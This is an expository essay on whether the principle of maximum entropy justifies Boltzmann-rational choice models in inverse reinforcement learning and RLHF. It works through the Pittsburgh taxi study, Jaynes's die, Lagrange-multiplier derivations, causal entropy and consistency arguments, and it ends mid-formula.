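# Does the principle of maximum entropy justify noisy rationality models in reward inference?

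## What does reward inference assume about people?

Reward inference uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they want. Its output is a reward function, which gives each outcome or course of behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. The evidence can be a demonstration, a choice between two alternatives, a correction, or the press of an off switch. Reward inference from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

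Reward inference is appealing because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of traffic, but it must also stay a safe distance behind one car and not cut in too close in front of another, and the designer has to balance these demands. Recordings of human drivers already contain a workable balance. Economists have long estimated preferences from sequences of choices in much the same way, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the mathematics they arrived at is closely similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning.

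### A driver's routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with taxis. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, more than 100,000 miles of driving, and cut the traces into about 13,000 trips. Their map had over 300,000 road segments. A complete route across it is a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states (here, road segments) and actions (here, turns at intersections). They summarised each route by 22 counts, such as miles on interstates, miles on local roads, and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a route was a weighted sum of its counts:

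reward(route) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ₂₂f₂₂

Here each f is a count and each θ is a weight, and the task is to find the weights. Expressed in seconds, each weight is the amount of time that the drivers seemed to treat as equivalent to a turn or to a mile of a certain kind of road.

Learning the weights is more useful than copying the drivers when a robot reaches a place they never went. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it has only memorised an expert's turns, it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert favours high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same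 idea at a much larger scale and reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, the model has 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips.

### From behaviour to reward

Suppose a driver takes the ring road home although the streets through town are two minutes quicker. She may dislike traffic lights, like the view, wrongly believe that the town is jammed, or have wanted the quick route and missed her turn. The GPS trace is the same in every case. It would also be the same if drivers habitually took the route they liked least, and then it would be evidence that she dislikes the ring road. Nobody believes drivers choose that way, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people choose that doesn't come from the data.

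An IRL problem is incomplete without an assumption about how reward relates to behavior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this relationship, which the algorithm has to invert, a "model of behavior". The simplest model is that people always take the best option available, but it has two problems. First, Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward function of all zeros fits anything a driver could do, because it makes every route equally good. Second, real drivers make mistakes, and after a few of them there may be no reward function, apart from trivial ones such as all zeros, under which everything the driver did was optimal.

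The usual remedy is to assume that people mostly choose well, but with some noise. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this lets the learner treat a bad choice as a random mistake, and that no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. Even then, the data usually leave more than one candidate reward function, and which candidates remain depends on the choice model.

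### Boltzmann rationality

The standard noisy model is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person who picks one option c from a choice set C, the options the learner assumes the person was choosing among. In the simplest case, where each option has a definite reward r(c), it reads

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Better options are exponentially more probable. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks them. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the best option takes all the probability.

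Take a driver who cares only about time and has three routes, of 20, 22 and 30 minutes. Let the reward be minus the number of minutes. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| 0.1 | .457 | .374 | .168 |
| 0.5 | .727 | .268 | .005 |
| 2 | .982 | .018 | below .001 |

The odds between two routes depend only on β times the difference in their rewards. Adding ten to every route's reward therefore leaves the odds unchanged, as does doubling every reward while halving β. This means we cannot tell from choices alone how strong a person's preference is and how reliably they act on it. The formula used by Ziebart and colleagues has no β, since the weights θ absorb it.

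To infer a reward, the learner applies Bayes's rule to the formula. The new probability of a reward function is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the observed choice. Suppose the 22-minute route is scenic, and the learner gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the driver cares only about time and that she also values scenery as much as saving six minutes. If β = 0.5, her taking the scenic route has probability .268 on the time-only hypothesis and .880 on the scenery hypothesis, so the odds move to about 3.3 to 1 in favour of scenery. They would move to only 1.4 to 1 if β were 0.1, and to about 56 to 1 if β were 2. The same trip can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence that she values scenery, depending on β, which the trip does not reveal.

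Reward inference also depends on which options the person is assumed to be choosing from. When a person compares two trajectories on a screen, both options are visible. When a person gives a demonstration, the learner has to assume that the alternatives were all the trajectories the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get this implicit set wrong and infer a worse reward as a result. They nonetheless apply the scheme broadly, even to switching a robot off. On their account, the person is choosing between "off" and doing nothing, so the robot can infer from being switched off that what it was about to do had a lower reward than standing still.

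The case with two options has become the most consequential one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to score responses, and training then steers the language model towards high scores. With only responses A and B in the choice set, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β r(A)) gives

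P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. With β = 1, a response that scores one point higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 per cent. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically hold β fixed. That amounts to assuming that all annotators are equally reliable on all comparisons and that their errors are random, with no systematic bias. The study of cab drivers' routes and the training of chatbots thus rely on the same kind of assumption about human error. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes the Boltzmann rule as the default model of stochastic choice across reinforcement learning.

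### Entropy and Jaynes's die

Many other rules also make better options more probable, so the exponential rule needs a justification. IRL papers most often justify it with the principle of maximum entropy.

Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, a fair six-sided die has an entropy of log 6, about 1.79, which is the most a six-sided die can have. A die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero. A related quantity, relative entropy, is Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler's measure of how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

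D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The relative entropy D(p‖q) measures how far p departs from the starting weights q, called the base measure. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If q is uniform over n options, D(p‖q) equals log n − H(p), so the distribution with the highest entropy is the one that departs least from uniform. Maximizing Shannon's entropy therefore assumes uniform starting weights, and other weights would generally lead to different answers.

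The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned entropy into a rule for reasoning. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student of statistical mechanics and was struck by how far beyond thermodynamics it applied. The principle Jaynes published in 1957 is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. A constraint is a condition the distribution must meet, usually a fixed average of some quantity.

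Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces the wording. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The problem is to decide what probability to assign to each face on the next toss.

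The average alone does not settle it. A die that shows only fours and fives, half the time each, averages 4.5. So does a die that shows three, four, five and six equally often. Both answers rule out ones and twos altogether, and nothing in the report supports that. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.39. The distribution with the highest entropy reaches about 1.61, and it is this one:

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
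|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |

Every face has some probability, and each is about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. The probability of a face is proportional to exp(0.371 × spots), which is the Boltzmann formula with spots in place of reward and 0.371 in place of β.

### The entropy defence

Ziebart and colleagues apply this reasoning to the taxis, with routes in place of the die's faces and the averages of the 22 counts in place of the average number of spots. Many distributions over routes match the drivers' averages, and most of them favour some routes over others without any basis in the counts. They therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which they describe as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires". Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional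 to the exponential of a weighted sum of its counts, and they read the weights as the drivers' reward function. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from a different constraint, that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a fixed amount on average.

The defence is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the method as matching the expert's averages "while making no other assumptions", and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) presents its result as "the least biased explanation of the data". Students also learn it from the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, which grew out of a course Stanford has run every year since 2017. The textbook lists maximum entropy IRL as one of three popular methods and says it selects the "least-committal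 reward function consistent with the demonstrations". It explains maximum entropy as staying as non-committal as possible beyond the constraints.

The textbook's prose describes a search for a distribution over reward functions, but its equations maximise the entropy of a distribution over trajectories. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, makes the same mistake when it describes the principle as choosing the reward function with the fewest additional assumptions. The method spreads probability over routes but returns a single set of reward weights, the one that makes the observed trips most probable. Ten trips and ten thousand trips with the same averages would yield the same weights, unless the designer adds a correction for small samples. Representing uncertainty about the reward itself requires a different tool, such as Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability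 to every candidate reward function but, as Gleave and Toyer report, is hard to scale up.

### A rule for learners and a claim about people

The phrase "least committal" conflates the question of whether maximising entropy is a sound way for the learner to get from a few known averages to a full set of probabilities with the question of whether people actually choose better options exponentially more often.

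Suppose Jaynes was right that someone who knows only the average of a die's tosses should adopt his six probabilities. The die may still never land on one or two. That would be no objection to Jaynes, because his probabilities describe a reasonable opinion, which can change when someone reports more tosses. In reward inference, however, the probabilities become the choice model, which the learner uses to interpret all later evidence. If people's mistakes don't follow the exponential pattern, the learner will misinterpret what they do, and may keep misinterpreting it however many trips it sees.

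The early papers switch between the two roles with little comment. Ziebart and colleagues first propose maximum entropy as a principled way to resolve ambiguity, which is a matter of good inference. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by the same four authors, then presents their approach as a model for predicting human decisions.

On 7,403 trips held back from training, the route that the 2008 model rated most likely shared 78.8 per cent of its distance, on average, with the route the driver took. The closest rival model scored 77.7 per cent, and picking the fastest route by expected travel time scored 72.4. This is decent evidence that the model predicts cab drivers' routes a little better than its competitors did. It is much weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, because nobody had an independent record of that to compare with the inferred weights.

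Whether the exponential pattern is true of people matters little to a designer who only wants a good imitation. If the reward is a weighted sum of the counts, a robot that reproduces the drivers' average counts earns as much reward as the drivers do, whatever the true weights are. Gleave and Toyer prove this by noting that equal averages, multiplied by the same weights, give equal totals. This guarantee does not help a designer who wants the weights themselves, whether to plan in a city with different roads or to score a response that no annotator has seen.

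The model can also be derived without the principle of maximum entropy. Economists get the same formula by assuming that random shocks with a particular distribution disturb people's preferences, and Pitis derives it from axioms about how an agent should choose. People might therefore be roughly Boltzmann-rational even if maximising entropy is a poor rule of inference. A learner that follows the rule might also model the driver wrongly, however good the rule is.

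## How does maximising entropy produce the Boltzmann choice rule?

If we maximise entropy while holding the average of some quantity fixed, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of a multiple of that quantity. This is where the exponential in the Boltzmann rule comes from. Jeon and colleagues fix the average reward, so they need a reward to start from, while Ziebart and colleagues fix average feature counts and derive a reward from the solution. The algebra is nearly identical, but the two results support different conclusions about people.

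### Fixing the average reward

Jeon and colleagues begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough and don't hunt for the best one. In their constraint, ε is the average shortfall from the best available reward:

Σ P(c) r(c) = max r(c) − ε

Take three options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a person who earns 1.5 on average, so that ε is 0.5. Call the probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. They must add up to 1, and p₁ + 2p₂ must equal 1.5. Two equations cannot pin down three unknowns, so a whole family of distributions meets the condition, with p₀ anywhere between 0 and .25. Here are five of them:

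| p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .500 | 0.693 |
| .050 | .400 | .550 | 0.845 |
| .116 | .268 | .616 | 0.901 |
| .200 | .100 | .700 | 0.802 |
| .250 | 0 | .750 | 0.562 |

The middle row has the highest entropy in the family. With three options we could find it by trial and error, but the method of Lagrange multipliers works for any number of them. It adds each constraint to the quantity we want to maximise, multiplied by an unknown number called a multiplier:

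L = −Σ p log p + β(Σ p r − 1.5) + μ(Σ p − 1)

Here β is the multiplier for the average reward, and μ is the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any single probability leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to each p is zero:

−log p − 1 + βr + μ = 0

Solving for p gives p = exp(μ − 1) × exp(βr). The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, it equals 1 divided by the sum of exp(βr) over all options. Substituting this value gives the Boltzmann rule. The exponential appears because entropy contains a logarithm, and most other measures of spread would give a different rule.

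If x = exp(β), the three options have weights 1, x and x², and the constraint on the average reduces to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = 2.303, so β is about 0.83 and the probabilities are .116, .268 and .616. Each option is 2.3 times as probable as the one worth a point less. No other distribution that meets the constraints has as much entropy, because mixing two different distributions that meet them gives a third that also meets them and has more entropy than the average of the two.

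The Lagrange multiplier β also measures how quickly the highest attainable entropy falls as the required average reward rises. If the person had to earn 1.51 on average instead of 1.5, that entropy would drop by about 0.008, which is roughly β times the extra 0.01 of reward. β increases as the person's average approaches the best possible reward, reaching 2.38 at a shortfall of 0.1. Random choice would produce a shortfall of 1 here, which makes β zero. For larger shortfalls, β is negative and the rule describes someone who tends to pick the worse options. Jeon and colleagues prove the general result that β falls steadily as ε rises.

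### Fixing the average counts

Ziebart and colleagues have no reward to begin with, only the 22 average counts that the model has to match. Writing ζ for a route, fₖ(ζ) for its k-th count and f̃ₖ for the average of that count in the demonstrations, the constraints are

Σ P(ζ) fₖ(ζ) = f̃ₖ for k = 1, …, 22.

There is one multiplier for each constraint, and we can call them θ₁ to θ₂₂. Setting the derivatives to zero as before gives

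P(ζ) = exp(θ₁f₁(ζ) + … + θ₂₂f₂₂(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all routes. These θs are the numbers that the previous section called reward weights. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, say plainly that the weight vector is the Lagrange multiplier for the matching constraint. They add that the constraint is also the reason why the reward is a weighted sum of the counts. So the weighted sum is not a finding about cab drivers. Had Ziebart and colleagues also matched the average of the squared number of left turns, the inferred reward would have contained a term in squared left turns.

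Sometimes no finite weights can match the observed averages. Suppose that no driver in the sample made a hard left turn. The model's average number of hard left turns must then be zero, so every route with a hard left must have a probability of exactly zero, which no finite weight can achieve. A common remedy is to let the model's averages differ from the observed ones by a small margin. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to penalising large weights, which keeps them finite.

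### Why maximum likelihood gives the same weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues find the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the demonstrated routes most probable. These weights also match the averages, which isn't obvious but can be seen in a small case.

Go back to the driver with routes of 20, 22 and 30 minutes, and suppose that in 100 trips she took them 60, 30 and 10 times. Her average trip lasted 21.6 minutes. If minutes are the only count, there is one weight to find:

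| Weight per minute | Model's average trip | Average log probability of her trips |
|---|---|---|
| −0.100 | 22.4 minutes | −0.942 |
| −0.185 | 21.6 minutes | −0.910 |
| −0.300 | 21.0 minutes | −0.949 |

With a weight of −0.1 on minutes, the model's trips are longer on average than her actual trips, and a heavier penalty would make her actual trips more probable. With a weight of −0.3, the model's trips are too short on average, and a lighter penalty would make her actual trips more probable. The likelihood is highest at the weight where the model's average trip length equals hers.

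This holds in general. The average log probability of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), where θ·f̃ is the weighted sum of the observed averages. Its slope with respect to each weight is the observed average of the corresponding count minus the model's average, so all the averages match at the peak, where every slope is zero. Substituting the exponential distribution into the Lagrangian gives log Z(θ) − θ·f̃, which is the average log probability with its sign reversed. The method of multipliers minimises this over θ, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood.

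An algorithm can therefore start with a guess at the weights, compute the average counts they imply, and compare these with the demonstrations. It then slightly raises each weight whose implied count is too low and lowers each whose count is too high. Computing the implied averages is the hard part, because there are too many routes through 300,000 road segments to list. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes over the map. The first works backwards from the destination and adds up, for each segment, the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from there. These totals give the probability of each turn. The second pass starts from the origin and uses those probabilities to compute how often the model's routes use each segment. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) report in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm computes these frequencies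 only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. In their experiments, an exact version recovered rewards better.

Assuming from the start that drivers choose routes by the Boltzmann rule, and fitting that model by maximum likelihood, gives the same weights as maximising entropy. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the principle of maximum entropy in particular. Maximum likelihood is usually justified on the grounds that its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, which requires the model to have the right form. When the form is wrong, it returns the exponential distribution closest to the observed one, as measured by relative entropy. The driver above took her three routes with frequencies .60, .30 and .10, but the fitted probabilities are .54, .37 and .09, a relative entropy of 0.012. A million more trips in the same proportions wouldn't change the fitted probabilities.

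The equivalence also fails when the reward is not a weighted sum of fixed counts. Gleave and Toyer note that maximum likelihood can still fit a non-linear reward, such as a neural network, but that matching averages no longer justifies the result. They add that the method "does still appear to work well in practice". RLHF reward models are neural networks, so this derivation doesn't cover them. Jeon and colleagues' derivation covers them because it doesn't restrict the form of the reward.

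### Random environments and causal entropy

So far, we have assumed that each action has a known outcome, as in Ziebart and colleagues' model of the Pittsburgh road network, where every turn leads to a known segment. In many problems the outcome depends partly on chance, so a trajectory records both what the person decided and what happened to them.

The 2008 paper handles luck with an approximation. It multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of the chance events in it. The approximation assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with an example they simplify from Ziebart's thesis. A traveller can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100. If we ignore discounting and give the middle of the long path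 no reward of its own, the 2008 formula gives these results:

| Trajectory | Chance × exp(reward) | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Long path, reaches goal | 1 × 2.72 | .667 |
| Shortcut, reaches goal | 0.5 × 2.72 | .333 |
| Shortcut, disaster | 0.5 × exp(−100) | almost 0 |

In the model, the traveller tries the shortcut one time in three and almost always succeeds. In reality, half of attempts end in disaster, and the shortcut's average reward is −49.5. Osa and colleagues trace the error to a bias term. Multiplying by a probability of one half is the same as subtracting log 2, or 0.69, from the reward, so the model works as if the traveller could secure good luck by giving up 0.69 points of reward.

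This also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the learner watches someone who always takes the long path out of ordinary caution. No penalty for the disaster, however large, pushes the predicted use of the shortcut below one third, so the model can fit this behaviour only by giving the long path a high reward of its own. The learner then mistakes the person's caution for a liking for the long path.

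Snoswell and colleagues derive the 2008 formula more rigorously, as the exact solution to a well-defined problem: matching the average counts while staying as close as possible, in relative entropy, to the trajectories that the environment's chance events alone would produce. The derivation is correct, but it also shows the source of the problem with the formula. The odds of the chance events enter as a base measure, so constraints can pull the solution away from them, even though a traveller cannot change the odds of a disaster from one half.

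Keeping the odds fixed and maximising the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories doesn't solve the problem either. With the same two paths and no constraint, there are three possible trajectories. Entropy is highest when each has a probability of one third, which requires the traveller to take the shortcut two times in three. This figure arises only because the shortcut can end in two ways. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the uncertainty about what the person does and the uncertainty about how the world responds. Maximising this sum favours actions with unpredictable results.

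Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the part that concerns the person. Causal entropy adds up, step by step, the uncertainty in each action given the states and actions up to that moment:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Here Aₜ is the action at step t, Sₜ is the state at that step, and H(· | ·) is the entropy that remains in the first quantity once we know the others. The formula conditions each action on states only up to Sₜ. When standard methods predict one sequence from another, they condition each action on the entire sequence of states, including later ones. That works for labelling the words of a finished sentence, but a traveller has to decide whether to take the shortcut before knowing how it will turn out.

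Maximising causal entropy subject to the same matching of averages, with the odds of chance events held fixed, gives a rule for each action in place of a formula for whole trajectories. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, it works backwards from the end:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + average of V over the states that may follow

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the available actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

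Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The rule now averages over luck before applying the exponential. The shortcut has a Q of −49.5 and the long path has a Q of 1, so the predicted probability of trying the shortcut falls from one in three to about one in 10²². When no luck is involved, the rule reduces to the earlier formula for whole trajectories, so the taxi derivation still holds for the road network as Ziebart and colleagues modelled it. Causal entropy also has a computational advantage. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximising it can be written as a convex problem, which has no false peaks for an algorithm to get stuck on, whereas maximising ordinary entropy cannot in general.

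These equations are nearly the ones that a planner solves to find the best course of action. A planner would set V(s) to the largest Q, but the formula above uses a soft maximum, which is always somewhat higher when there is more than one action. If two actions are each worth 5, V is 5.69. Gleave and Toyer therefore describe the method as modelling someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. This is an unobjectionable way to describe a learner's uncertainty about what the person will do, but an odd way to describe the person, since few commuters would be better off by 0.69 because they could choose at random between two equally good roads instead of having only one.

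### From multiplier to reward

Ziebart and colleagues' derivation introduces θ as a multiplier that enforces a constraint, then interprets it as what the driver wants. The mathematics doesn't justify that interpretation. Jaynes's die problem also has a multiplier, 0.371 per spot, which reflects how far the reported average departs from 3.5. It doesn't explain the departure, and nobody interprets it as a preference for sixes. Jaynes was careful about this distinction in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, which introduced the maximum entropy principle and presented statistical mechanics as a form of inference rather than a physical theory.

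The same applies to the drivers' multipliers. The weight on interstate miles is positive when the drivers cover more of them than they would if routes were as evenly spread as the other constraints allow. They might do so because they like interstates, because a dispatcher told them to, or out of habit. If the averages are the same, the weight is the same whatever the reason, but it reflects what the drivers want only in the first case.

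Researchers differ in how much significance they give this. In an early paper, Ziebart and colleagues write that modelling human behaviour "is reduced to recovering a context-sensitive utility function", where utility is another word for reward. They are more guarded in their 2010 paper, where they advise reading utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions", meaning numbers that raise or lower a probability. *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modelling Human Attention Switching* (2016) introduces θ as the multiplier, then says the resulting behaviour "can be interpreted as" close to optimal for a reward with those weights. The recent *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* describes the reward as "recovered implicitly through the feature-matching constraint".

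Gleave and Toyer argue that we are "(somewhat) justified" in reading θ as reward weights because the equations for Q and V closely resemble a planner's, with θ·f in place of the reward. The resemblance does show that the fitted behaviour is what a soft planner with reward θ·f would do. But many things behave as if they were planning for a reward, including the die, which can be written as a soft planner with one decision.

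One can also do without the interpretation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) shows that, when the method puts no restriction on the form of the reward, IRL is the dual of the problem of finding behaviour that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. The inferred costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, are the Lagrange multipliers of that problem. On this view, the reward is only a means of reproducing the expert's behaviour, and IRL no longer aims to learn what anybody wants.

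We can interpret the multipliers as what drivers want if we assume that each driver's reward is a weighted sum of the 22 counts, and that drivers choose routes with probabilities proportional to the exponential of that reward. The fitted weights then estimate the true ones, and come close given enough varied trips. A simulation in the 2010 paper nearly meets this assumption by construction. Ziebart and colleagues took the optimal controller for a hovering helicopter with a known cost function, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They then inferred a cost function from the flights. Judged by the true costs, the best controller for the inferred costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. For human drivers, though, the assumption is Boltzmann rationality itself, which the derivation was supposed to support. It cannot do so if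 we must already assume Boltzmann rationality to infer anything about rewards.

Jeon and colleagues avoid this circularity because their derivation assumes a reward from the start. It shows that if the person's reward is r and they fall short of the best by ε on average, the Boltzmann probabilities are the least committal ones for their choices. The learner doesn't know the person's reward, so it calculates these probabilities for each candidate reward, uses them as likelihoods, and compares the candidates by Bayes's rule.

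For that comparison Jeon and colleagues use the same β for every candidate, which doesn't fit well with the derivation, where β is whatever number satisfies the constraint and so depends on the reward and the options. Suppose the learner sets β to 0.83 and considers two hypotheses about three options, that they are worth 0, 1 and 2 or that they are worth 0, 1 and 10. The person falls short of the best option by 0.5 on average under the first hypothesis, but by only 0.007 under the second. Keeping the shortfall at 0.5 under the second hypothesis would require a β of 0.38. If a fourth option worth 0 joins the original three and the person still averages 1.5, β rises from 0.83 to 1.10, even though the shortfall is the same. A learner could recompute β for each hypothesis and each choice set, but it would then have to know ε, which is measured in units of the reward it is trying to find.

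Even if we know r and ε, and set aside whether an average is the right thing to know about a person, the derivation describes a real person only if their choices are as widely spread as the average allows. Their mistakes must have no pattern beyond how much reward they lose. Jeon and colleagues present the Boltzmann rule as adding no further assumptions about the person's choice, and they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality "are in fact equivalent". The first claim is reasonable as a description of the learner's knowledge, because a learner who knows only the average has no grounds for predicting any particular pattern. But this doesn't give the learner grounds to think the person's mistakes have no pattern.

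Simon's satisficer is a counterexample to the equivalence. Someone who accepts any option worth at least 1, and doesn't care which, will choose between the options worth 1 and 2 by something like a coin toss and never take the option worth 0. Their average reward is 1.5, which satisfies the constraint, and their choices are the first row of the table of five distributions. The Boltzmann rule predicts that they will pick the option worth 0 12 per cent of the time. If a learner applied the rule to a long record of their choices without knowing the rewards, it would infer that the options worth 1 and 2 were equally good and that the other was far worse.

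## What reasons are there to maximise entropy?

The algebra shows what follows from maximising entropy, but not why a learner should do so. Jaynes argued that any other distribution adds information that nobody has. Seeking a stronger justification, some later writers derived the rule from conditions that any consistent method of inference should meet, and others from a forecasting game in which the highest-entropy distribution protects the forecaster against the worst case. Jaynes also gave a counting argument, the concentration theorem, which is easier to judge alongside Bayesian conditioning. As given here, all of these arguments start from uniform weights on the options.

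### Adding nothing to the evidence

*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) begins with a demand for objectivity, which is that we should assign the same probabilities in two problems where we have the same information. Jaynes limits this demand to "testable" information, meaning information that we can check any proposed distribution against. The statement that a person earns an average reward of 1.5 is testable. His example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. This may well be informative, but nobody knows how to check a distribution against it.

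Testable information is usually consistent with many distributions. If two engineers chose among them by taste, they would infer different rewards from the same taxi trips. Objectivity therefore requires a rule for choosing, and Jaynes wants the rule to use only the testable information. The abstract of *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* describes the maximum entropy estimate as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

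For the person who averages 1.5 over the three options worth 0, 1 and 2, the highest-entropy distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, (.116, .268, .616), with entropy 0.901. Another distribution with the same average, (.25, 0, .75), rules out the middle option without evidence and has entropy 0.562. The gap of 0.339 equals the relative entropy between the two distributions, and the same equality holds for any distribution that meets the constraint. The forecaster who uses the second distribution therefore claims to know about half a bit more about each choice, where one bit answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

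This is a good argument against arbitrary choices, but it doesn't fully justify maximising entropy. A learner could commit to even less by not picking a distribution and reporting only that the worst option has a probability between 0 and .25. Reward inference can't easily work like that, because Bayes's rule needs a definite probability for whatever the person did. But then the need to choose a single distribution comes from the method of calculation, not from the evidence.

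Calling a distribution "least committal" also presupposes a measure of commitment. The sum of the squared probabilities is another natural measure, lowest when all options are equally probable and highest when one is certain. Among the distributions that average 1.5, the one with the lowest sum of squares is (.083, .333, .583). Its probabilities rise in equal steps of .25, whereas Boltzmann probabilities rise in equal ratios. By this measure, the Boltzmann distribution is slightly overcommitted, and the argument so far gives no reason to prefer Shannon's measure.

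Jaynes concludes that the maximum entropy principle makes reliable predictions only about quantities on which its distribution is sharply peaked. In one of his examples, an impurity atom may occupy any of many sites in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have supplied one average. The maximum entropy distribution gives an estimate of 0.48 for a related quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, but Jaynes adds that the true value could reasonably be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83. Statistical mechanics has many sharply peaked quantities, with typical relative widths of about one part in a million million, because a gas has so many molecules. The distribution over a single person's next choice is much less sharply peaked. In the three-option example, the most probable option has a probability of only .616.

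He even says that the principle is most useful where observed frequencies disagree with its predictions. That makes sense if a mismatch shows that the investigator has left out a constraint. But it is a strange recommendation for a choice model, because a learner with the wrong frequencies will misread what people want.

### Conditions of consistency

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to justify the principle without first assuming a measure of information. They asked which rules of inference give the same answer when a problem can be solved in two legitimate ways. In *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, Jizba and Korbel (2018) list Shore and Johnson's conditions as follows:

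- Uniqueness: the rule gives one answer.
- Permutation invariance: the order or labelling of the options makes no difference, so a road keeps its probability if we rename it.
- Subset independence: if the information concerns separate groups of options, working within each group gives the same result as working with all the options at once.
- System independence: if independent constraints concern independent systems, it doesn't matter whether we treat the systems separately or jointly.
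- Maximality: with no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Each of these conditions is hard to object to. Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon's entropy, or something that always gives the same answers, satisfies them all. If they were right, the learner who prefers sums of squares would have to break at least one condition.

Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed this and similar proofs and found them flawed, or dependent on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the conditions, he showed, admits a whole family of rules. In Jizba and Korbel's statement of his theorem, a rule meets the conditions if and only if it maximises

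U(p) = (Σ p^α)^(1/(1−α))

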